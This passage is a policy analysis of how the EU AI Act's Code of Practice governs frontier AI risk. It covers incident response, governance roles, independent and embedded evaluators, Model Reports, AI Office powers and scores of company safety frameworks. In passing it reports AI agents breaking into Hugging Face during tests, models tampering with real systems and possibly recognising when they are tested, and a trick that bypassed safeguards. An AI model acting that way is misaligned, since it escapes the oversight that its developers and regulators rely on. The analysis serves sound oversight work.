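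Incidents can also show that a company's safety margin is too small. After restricting access in mid-October 2027, the company in the hospital example estimates the remaining added harm at EUR 25 million a year, or one extra incident every two years at EUR 50 million per incident. By mid-January, it knows of three hospital attacks in which criminals used the AI model. Its risk model predicts about one successful attack every three months even without the AI model, so perhaps only two of the three needed the AI model's help. If the estimate were right and attacks were independent, the chance of two or more such incidents within three months would be less than 1%. Two attacks by one gang using the same method would be weaker evidence, but the company should still doubt its estimate.

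Suppose the company raises the estimate to EUR 100 million. Its old figure was too low by a factor of four, so it can no longer defend a margin that only doubles the estimate. If it multiplies the estimate by four instead and keeps the ceiling of EUR 60 million, it must bring the new estimate down to EUR 15 million before it can find the risk acceptable. Until then, it has to restrict the model further or withdraw it.

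Finally, the company must ask whether its Framework contributed to the incident. If nobody on duty at night was allowed to suspend accounts, a better filter is not enough. If no trigger point covered tests of unreleased models, the company should add one. Only the incident reports have fixed deadlines, so a company could send them all on time and still base its decisions on the old estimate.

### How far companies still only react

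The 2026 incidents suggest that companies still strengthen many of their safeguards only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI had monitors, an early sighting in May and an alarm on 27 June, but did not put these together and decide to stop the tests. It only stopped them and connected them with Hugging Face more than three weeks after the alarm.

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented. This explanation fits Anthropic's configuration error well. OpenAI's case is less clear, since its agents used previously unknown flaws. But security teams normally assume that some software has unknown flaws, so they don't rely on a single barrier. OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several independent controls.

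There are also signs of a more forward-looking approach. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was certain the model was at the Critical level, and companies have begun to disclose cases that caused little or no damage. But both came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is too early to tell whether they will last.

The AI Office could check this by asking companies how long it took from the first warning to the decision to stop, for near misses as well as serious incidents. It could compare these times with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If the times fall and more of the first warnings come from the companies' own monitoring, the process is working better. A low number of reported incidents would be much weaker evidence of improvement, because companies can't report model misbehaviour they haven't noticed.

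## Responsibility inside the company and outside checks

When a monitoring tool raised an alarm at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, staff found the cause but advised that the test could continue. An alarm only helps if someone must act on it, so Commitment 8 of the Code requires companies to decide in advance who is responsible for systemic risk. Independent evaluators and the AI Office check the company's work from outside.

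### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company presumably fulfils the measure if it assigns them like this:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
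| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | For example a head of internal audit, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

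A company may distribute the work differently, but it must show that the responsibilities are clear. In small and medium-sized companies, a single board member can do the committee's work, and the board, rather than an audit team, can review the process, for instance by approving the Framework assessment.

The arrangement closely resembles the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes and many banks use, although the Code does not name it. In that model, the managers whose work creates a risk also manage it (the first line, "ownership" in the Code), specialists advise and challenge them (the second, "support and monitoring"), and internal auditors tell the board whether both are doing their jobs (the third, "assurance"). The Code assigns oversight to the board itself.

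The hospital example shows why the person who monitors risk is not allowed to run research or products. The company can release its model only if it estimates the remaining added harm at EUR 30 million a year or less. Suppose its analysts could defend any figure between EUR 15 million and EUR 40 million. A head of product whose bonus depends on a release on 1 June has a strong reason to prefer a figure near the bottom of that range, and may not notice the bias. A chief risk officer with no sales target has less reason to prefer a low figure.

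The head of product still owns the risk, presumably because the people who build a product can do the most to make it safer. If only the risk department were responsible, everyone else could leave safety to it.

But a separate job title does not guarantee independence. The risk officer may own shares in the company and report to a chief executive who badly wants the release. The risk officer also has no power under Measure 8.1 to stop a release. A company could therefore meet the presumption even if it overruled every objection its risk officer made. Since companies must keep track of their key decisions, the AI Office could ask how often the risk officer objected and what happened next.

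Measure 8.2 requires the board and senior management to ensure that everyone with a responsibility has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook. When the company in the example learned of the trick that bypassed its safeguards, its risk team had to repeat many tests, and those tests use machines that would otherwise serve paying customers.

Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that staff use, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy. They also include not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. A company could miss one of these indicators and still comply with the measure, but EU whistleblower law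 applies separately.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published its study of how companies should interpret Commitment 8. The study covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, then sets out implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. These are recommendations, but a company that departs from them should probably be ready to explain why.

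The wording of Measure 8.1 suggests questions for such a checklist. Which committee oversees systemic risk? Does anyone who monitors it also run research or products? Do the auditors report to the board, or only to the executives whose work they check? A company that can't answer each question in one sentence has probably not defined its responsibilities clearly.

### When outsiders must test the model

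Internal auditors work for the company, so Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment. The company doesn't need external evaluators if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

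The think tank interface recommended a very similar rule, with outside assessments by default and an exemption only after an unsuccessful four-week search. The Code's version is slightly looser, because it gives the public call as just one example of a search. A company could also offer terms so unattractive that no suitable evaluator accepts them. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If the company in the example therefore multiplied its estimate by four instead of two, its original EUR 20 million of remaining harm would count as EUR 80 million, and it could not release the model.

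Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. They must also be independent. The Code defines this as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaching conclusions free from its control.

This definition does not rule out payment. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but said that pooled or government funding would be better. A large consultancy can afford to lose one client, but a small research group that gets half its income from one AI company may depend on it financially, however honest its staff are.

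External evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers. These include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, past test results, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because it could use this data to train the model to pass the tests.

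After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to any written reasoning the two versions produce. It must publish the criteria it uses to select the evaluators.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

The Code forbids the company to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who test the model after release and publish what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

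Suppose that, in the example, an outside evaluator told the company about the trick on Monday 4 October 2027. The company could normally delay the evaluator's publication until 15 November, ignoring public holidays. It may delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A trick that anyone can copy is a good example, so the evaluator might have to wait until the company has fixed the problem. The danger is that a slow fix could then justify a long delay in publication.

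Evaluators who test the model before release have weaker protection. The company must include their available reports in its Model Report and let them control publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The 30-day limit applies only to testing after release. An evaluator who agrees to strict confidentiality terms may therefore have fewer rights than a researcher who finds the same problem after release.

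The AI Office is also working on how to judge the evaluators. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants proposed criteria for financial and management independence and suggested clarifying the scoring. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

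If the Office publishes enough of the system, a company could tell before signing a contract whether an evaluator is likely to qualify. Interface goes further and proposes a formal accreditation scheme. That would give companies more certainty, but a standard set while the field is this young could shut out good new evaluators.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

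Embedded evaluation is meant to solve this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified independent outsiders employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI both started such programmes in autumn 2026, on rather different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio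 and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreement. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in some detail. They differ from METR's at Anthropic as follows:

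| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A few models (at least one internal-only), selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None over publication | None over the report as a whole, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
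| Disclosing the limits | METR may say whether its findings depend on redacted evidence | Transluce may say which requests OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, although Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and the use of OpenAI's workspace and devices.

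OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but several safety researchers were disappointed with the access assessors received. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

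The critics have a good point about messages and conversations, because test transcripts alone would only show what the agents did. An assessor who could also read what staff wrote to each other after the alarm of 27 June might learn why they let the test continue.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably an even greater weakness, because it amounts to a veto over those results and an internal model led the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A committee like this could hold the oversight responsibility under Measure 8.1, so even if the public never sees the full results, they will reach people who should be able to act on them.

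Anthropic's terms are better, but they do not let the public check the evidence. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone, especially since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

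These programmes do not automatically satisfy the Code, because Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing for each systemic risk. A study of alignment tests provides little evidence about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI would still need qualified evaluators for that risk, unless an exception applied.

The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. It wants to discuss which extra qualifications the evaluators need, who should grade them, and whether they should see training data, usage logs and incident records. It also asks when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Contracts would be better if they let evaluators send the unredacted report to the AI Office. Companies have good reasons to hide training methods from competitors, but those reasons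 apply much less to a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality.

### What a Model Report must contain

The AI Office learns about a model mainly from the Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the model, how the company developed it, and how people use it or will use it, including to build or test other models. The company must also explain how it intends the model to behave by stating the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse, and by supplying the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins).

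The core of the report is Measure 7.2, on the reasons for proceeding. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also say whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

For cyber offence, the company in the hospital example could write that refusals and filters remove 80% of the EUR 100 million of added harm, which leaves EUR 40 million after the safety margin, below its ceiling of EUR 60 million. This argument would fail if any of the following happened:

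- The safeguards removed less than 70% of the added harm.
- The added harm without safeguards rose above EUR 150 million, for instance because the number of criminal groups grew from 200 to more than 300 for reasons unrelated to the model.
- A test or incident showed that the company's estimates had been too low by more than the safety margin allows.

The first condition was met in October 2027, when the trick cut the reduction to 50%. The company then had to update its report, and it could hardly argue that nothing material had changed, because it had set the 70% limit itself. A company that writes only "if the risk increases substantially" has much more room to argue later that nothing material has changed. The AI Office should therefore insist on measurable conditions, at least where the company's own justification uses numbers.

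Measure 7.3 requires the company to provide the evidence behind the decision. For every relevant model evaluation, the company must explain how it ran and scored the test and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The Office can ask for more. Even a few samples can reveal a basic fault. If two of five show the model failing only because a program crashed, the score probably underestimates what the model can do. But a fault that affects 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of five samples.

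The company must also describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and which safeguards it plans to add. Under Measure 7.4, it includes outside evaluators' reports or explains why it had none. Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a new way to make models more capable or signs that people find a model's written reasoning harder to follow.

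Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the unredacted report, except where national security law requires redactions. That exception could matter for American companies whose models the US government also tests. If the law required a company to redact its most worrying cyber results, the Office would have to decide whether to accept the rest of the report without seeing them.

### What the AI Office can demand and order

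A company can hide a problem by writing a reassuring report, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to look further. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission set up by regulation to support enforcement.

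Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft implementing regulation specified that this includes the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which supported the change. Under those terms, the regulator could demand more access than OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce.

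Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require risk reduction only if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company then offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

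In the hospital example, the AI Office might ask in January 2028 for the logs of the accounts involved in the three break-ins. If the logs didn't show why the filter failed, the Office could test the filter with requests spread over several accounts. If the tests raised a serious and substantiated concern, it could order the company to block such requests, or to restrict access until it has.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion could be fined up to EUR 1.2 billion. The Commission's powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, Stan, 2026). For a company that earns much of its revenue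 in Europe, an order to withdraw its best model would probably be a greater threat than the fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office began sending formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, soon after its powers took effect, and had sent them to more than 30 companies around the world by 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. The Commission did not name the companies, but its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that the Commission suspects the recipients of breaking the law.

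The document was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, concludes that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, written the necessary documents, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative, so the requests marked a clear change.

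The Office also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel in July 2025 because they saw gaps in the existing legal protection. Whistleblowers can reveal problems that are missing from a Model Report. For instance, an engineer at the company in the example might know that the team had never tested the filter against an attack spread over several accounts.

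A formal investigation would test the Office better than the requests did, because sending the same questionnaire to 30 companies takes far less expertise than judging whether a leading AI developer has assessed its risks properly.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

In 2025, the drafting chairs wanted 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the AI Act. They also criticised how the Commission hires. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, recruited quickly by approaching leading researchers directly and paying far more than government usually does. The chairs warned that much of the best talent would go to the institute unless the Commission made similar changes.

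By June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said that most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency provided support. She added that companies would soon have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

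Her reply addresses expertise better than staff numbers, since the safety unit had less than half the staff the chairs wanted. To estimate roughly how much this shortfall matters, suppose 12 companies each have three models and each model needs two reports a year, making 72 reports. If 20 of the 40 safety staff only read reports, at 220 working days a year, each report would get about 61 days of one person's time, which should be enough for a careful review. With 300 models and 600 reports, each would get about seven days.

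Repeating the tests takes much more work. If five people need 20 business days for one evaluation, that is 100 person-days, more than the whole review of a report in the first case. The Office can therefore repeat only a few tests a year, and the same staff also have to handle incidents, investigations and work on the rules.

The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and can consult the scientific panel. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts are separate from the evaluators whom companies choose, and the European Commission's call for the July workshop expressly excluded their requirements from the discussion. Outside experts can run tests, but the Office's own staff have to decide which company to examine, what to look for and whether the answer is good enough.

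The current staff can probably supervise a small group of leading companies if they concentrate on the most dangerous models and can rely on good external evaluations. They could not do this for hundreds of models, so the Commission will need to either raise the compute threshold or greatly expand the safety unit. Raising the threshold would be quicker, but it would not help the Office investigate several complicated incidents at once, as it had to in the summer of 2026.

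## What providers' frameworks and reports show so far

The AI Office can demand a company's internal records. Everyone else has to judge the companies by what they publish, such as safety frameworks, reports on their models and occasional admissions that something went wrong. Four signs would suggest that a company is getting better at managing risk:

- It detects dangers earlier, ideally before they cause harm.
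- Its tests tell it more about what its models and safeguards can do.
- It admits departures from its own rules and repairs them.
- It does not loosen its limits without a good reason, such as evidence that a danger is smaller than it thought.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. For instance, a company that admits ten departures may be more honest than one that admits none.

### How the frameworks score

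In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary, although a few governments have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement. They found limited evidence of how well risk management works in practice.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what companies already did or promised. It searches the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments. For most measures, it finds passages from at least five companies, which weakens the objection that the Code makes unrealistic demands. But a relevant passage is weak evidence that a company carries out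 a measure, and the paper does not present its results as evidence of legal compliance.

In December 2025, Stelling and five co-authors applied a much stricter measure in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

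| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The results of the two studies are compatible, because a sentence can be relevant to a measure in the Code without letting an outsider predict what the company will do. For example, many companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate".

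The gap is widest for governance, which should be the easiest part to improve because it needs no new science. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The Code now covers both, so a repeat of the study should find higher scores. If it doesn't, the companies either have not changed or are reporting their changes only to the AI Office.

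These scores measure written commitments, so a company's score may not reflect how careful it is in practice. The criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose points. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. The researchers may also not have scored the document that matters most to the regulator, because Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond its general policy in separate documents.

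The newest broad comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
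| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

Of the eight companies with earlier grades, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. Part of the change may be due to the method, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert.

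The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves. It also admits that poor practice is hard to distinguish from poor transparency. This matters most for Mistral, which came last although it signed the whole Code of Practice. The institute urges Mistral to publish a full safety framework, but outsiders can't know whether the company has already given one to the AI Office.

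The Index is not a fully independent check on the scoring study either, because its indicators and evidence for safety frameworks come from the same organisation. Some of the Index's other indicators reward agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, neither of which the Code requires.

### Have companies loosened their limits?

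Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. But their revisions have also added safeguards and widened the range of risks covered.

| Revision | Added or strengthened | Weakened or removed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular Risk Reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases | The promise to hold back without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | One company's restraint cannot keep the overall risk low |
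| OpenAI, version 1 to 2 (April 2025) | Risks from misaligned models during internal use | Persuasion as a tracked risk, and the bar on releasing models above "medium" risk | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | Earlier warning levels, stricter protection against theft | Nothing among the main changes | A general aim of staying ahead of emerging risks |

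Anthropic made the most important change, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 2.2 publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

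Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that is much weaker than a commitment.

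Anthropic explained the change openly, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It had also found its capability thresholds ambiguous, governments slow to act, and some of the strongest safeguards perhaps impossible for one company to build. These are serious reasons, but none is evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought, and a company can use competition to justify loosening almost any limit.

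In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that the level of ability it originally set did not require them. Others can dispute that judgement, but it is a better kind of reason for a revision because it concerns the size of the danger.

Small changes in wording can also move a provider's limits. Anthropic has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research. In February 2026, it said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached the previous version. It has since clarified the new definition twice. The threshold now requires, roughly, that overall progress run at twice the rate expected without much help from AI and also twice the fastest earlier rate.

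Suppose progress used to run at 2 units a year and would have slowed to 1 without AI, but AI keeps it at 2. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would have happened, but the threshold isn't met, because that would take 4 units a year. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect. That is defensible, but in both clarifications Anthropic settled on a reading that is harder to meet while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

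OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on use in political campaigns and monitoring after release. It also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change was less drastic than it sounds.

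OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the requirements for reducing risk as stronger than before. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the new requirements committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

Google DeepMind's latest revision does best on this test. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes two main changes. New "Tracked Capability Levels" trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and a higher security standard, like the Code's, covers insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The previous version, from September 2025, had already added the risks of harmful manipulation and of models resisting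 shutdown or modification, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

### Frameworks written for regulators

Companies now also write frameworks to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California law. The framework follows the Code's order closely, from identification and analysis to the acceptance decision. It has risk tiers for all four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own policy but covered again once the Code required it.

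On 31 July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. This was two days before the Commission's powers took effect, and ten days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The timing illustrates the limits of such a statement, since a company can truthfully write that it monitors its models, as the Code expects, and still not have run its monitors on the test that went wrong.

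California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also publish a justification for any material change to the framework within 30 days, which is close to the fourth sign of improvement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These laws give the public information that the EU rules largely reserve for the AI Office, but companies that can be fined for breaking their own commitments also have a reason to keep them vague.

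### Departures that companies have admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed four ways in which it had not met the full letter of it:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without changing the policy. It then clarified the wording.
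- In one area, its tests were not designed to show that a model stayed a required distance below the danger level. It then replaced that requirement with a more general one.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times. It then began to track such gaps systematically.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing the list, since few companies have published anything similar. But it changed its practice only in the last case and changed the rule in the other three. Changing the rule is sometimes right, and Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. However, if a company responds to most problems by changing its rules, it can fully comply with its policy without becoming any safer.

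A larger departure came to light in August 2026, when *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been off for 11 months, on roughly 400,000 exchanges with contractors a day. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the added danger was probably limited, but an automatic daily check could have revealed the gap almost immediately. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict, which counts in its favour, but it was slow to detect the problem.

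### Earlier detection and better tests

The best public example of earlier detection is OpenAI's warning about Astra during the model's development. Anthropic's August report also covers models it had not released. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company was already using the more capable of two such models heavily for its own work.

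In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, because its models had already attacked real systems. The Code requires providers to correct their estimates after an incident, but such corrections are evidence that providers learn from incidents rather than foresee them.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance, eight times as high. Anthropic does list reasons it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise when they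 are being tested more often than it believes.

Progress is clearer in testing safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but outsiders' discoveries are a better basis for comparison than a benchmark Anthropic designed.

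Tests of what the models can do have made less progress. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so these tests can no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, though they don't prove that it is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

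### What GovAI found on biological risk

GovAI's October 2026 study of biological risk under the AI Act identified three obstacles to oversight. Attention to trusted access programmes is uneven, companies' evaluations are hard to compare, and outsiders can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings.

Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, 16% with last year's model and 20% with the new one. A company can correctly report that the new model doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, or that it raises the rate by a quarter compared with last year's model. If two companies with the same results chose different baselines, a regulator who saw only the headline figures might think one model was far more dangerous than the other.

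Companies use different baselines. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. The thresholds also cover different attackers, with OpenAI concerned about novices and Anthropic about a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist. So even if both companies reported that their models were below their thresholds, the AI Office could not conclude that the models were equally safe.

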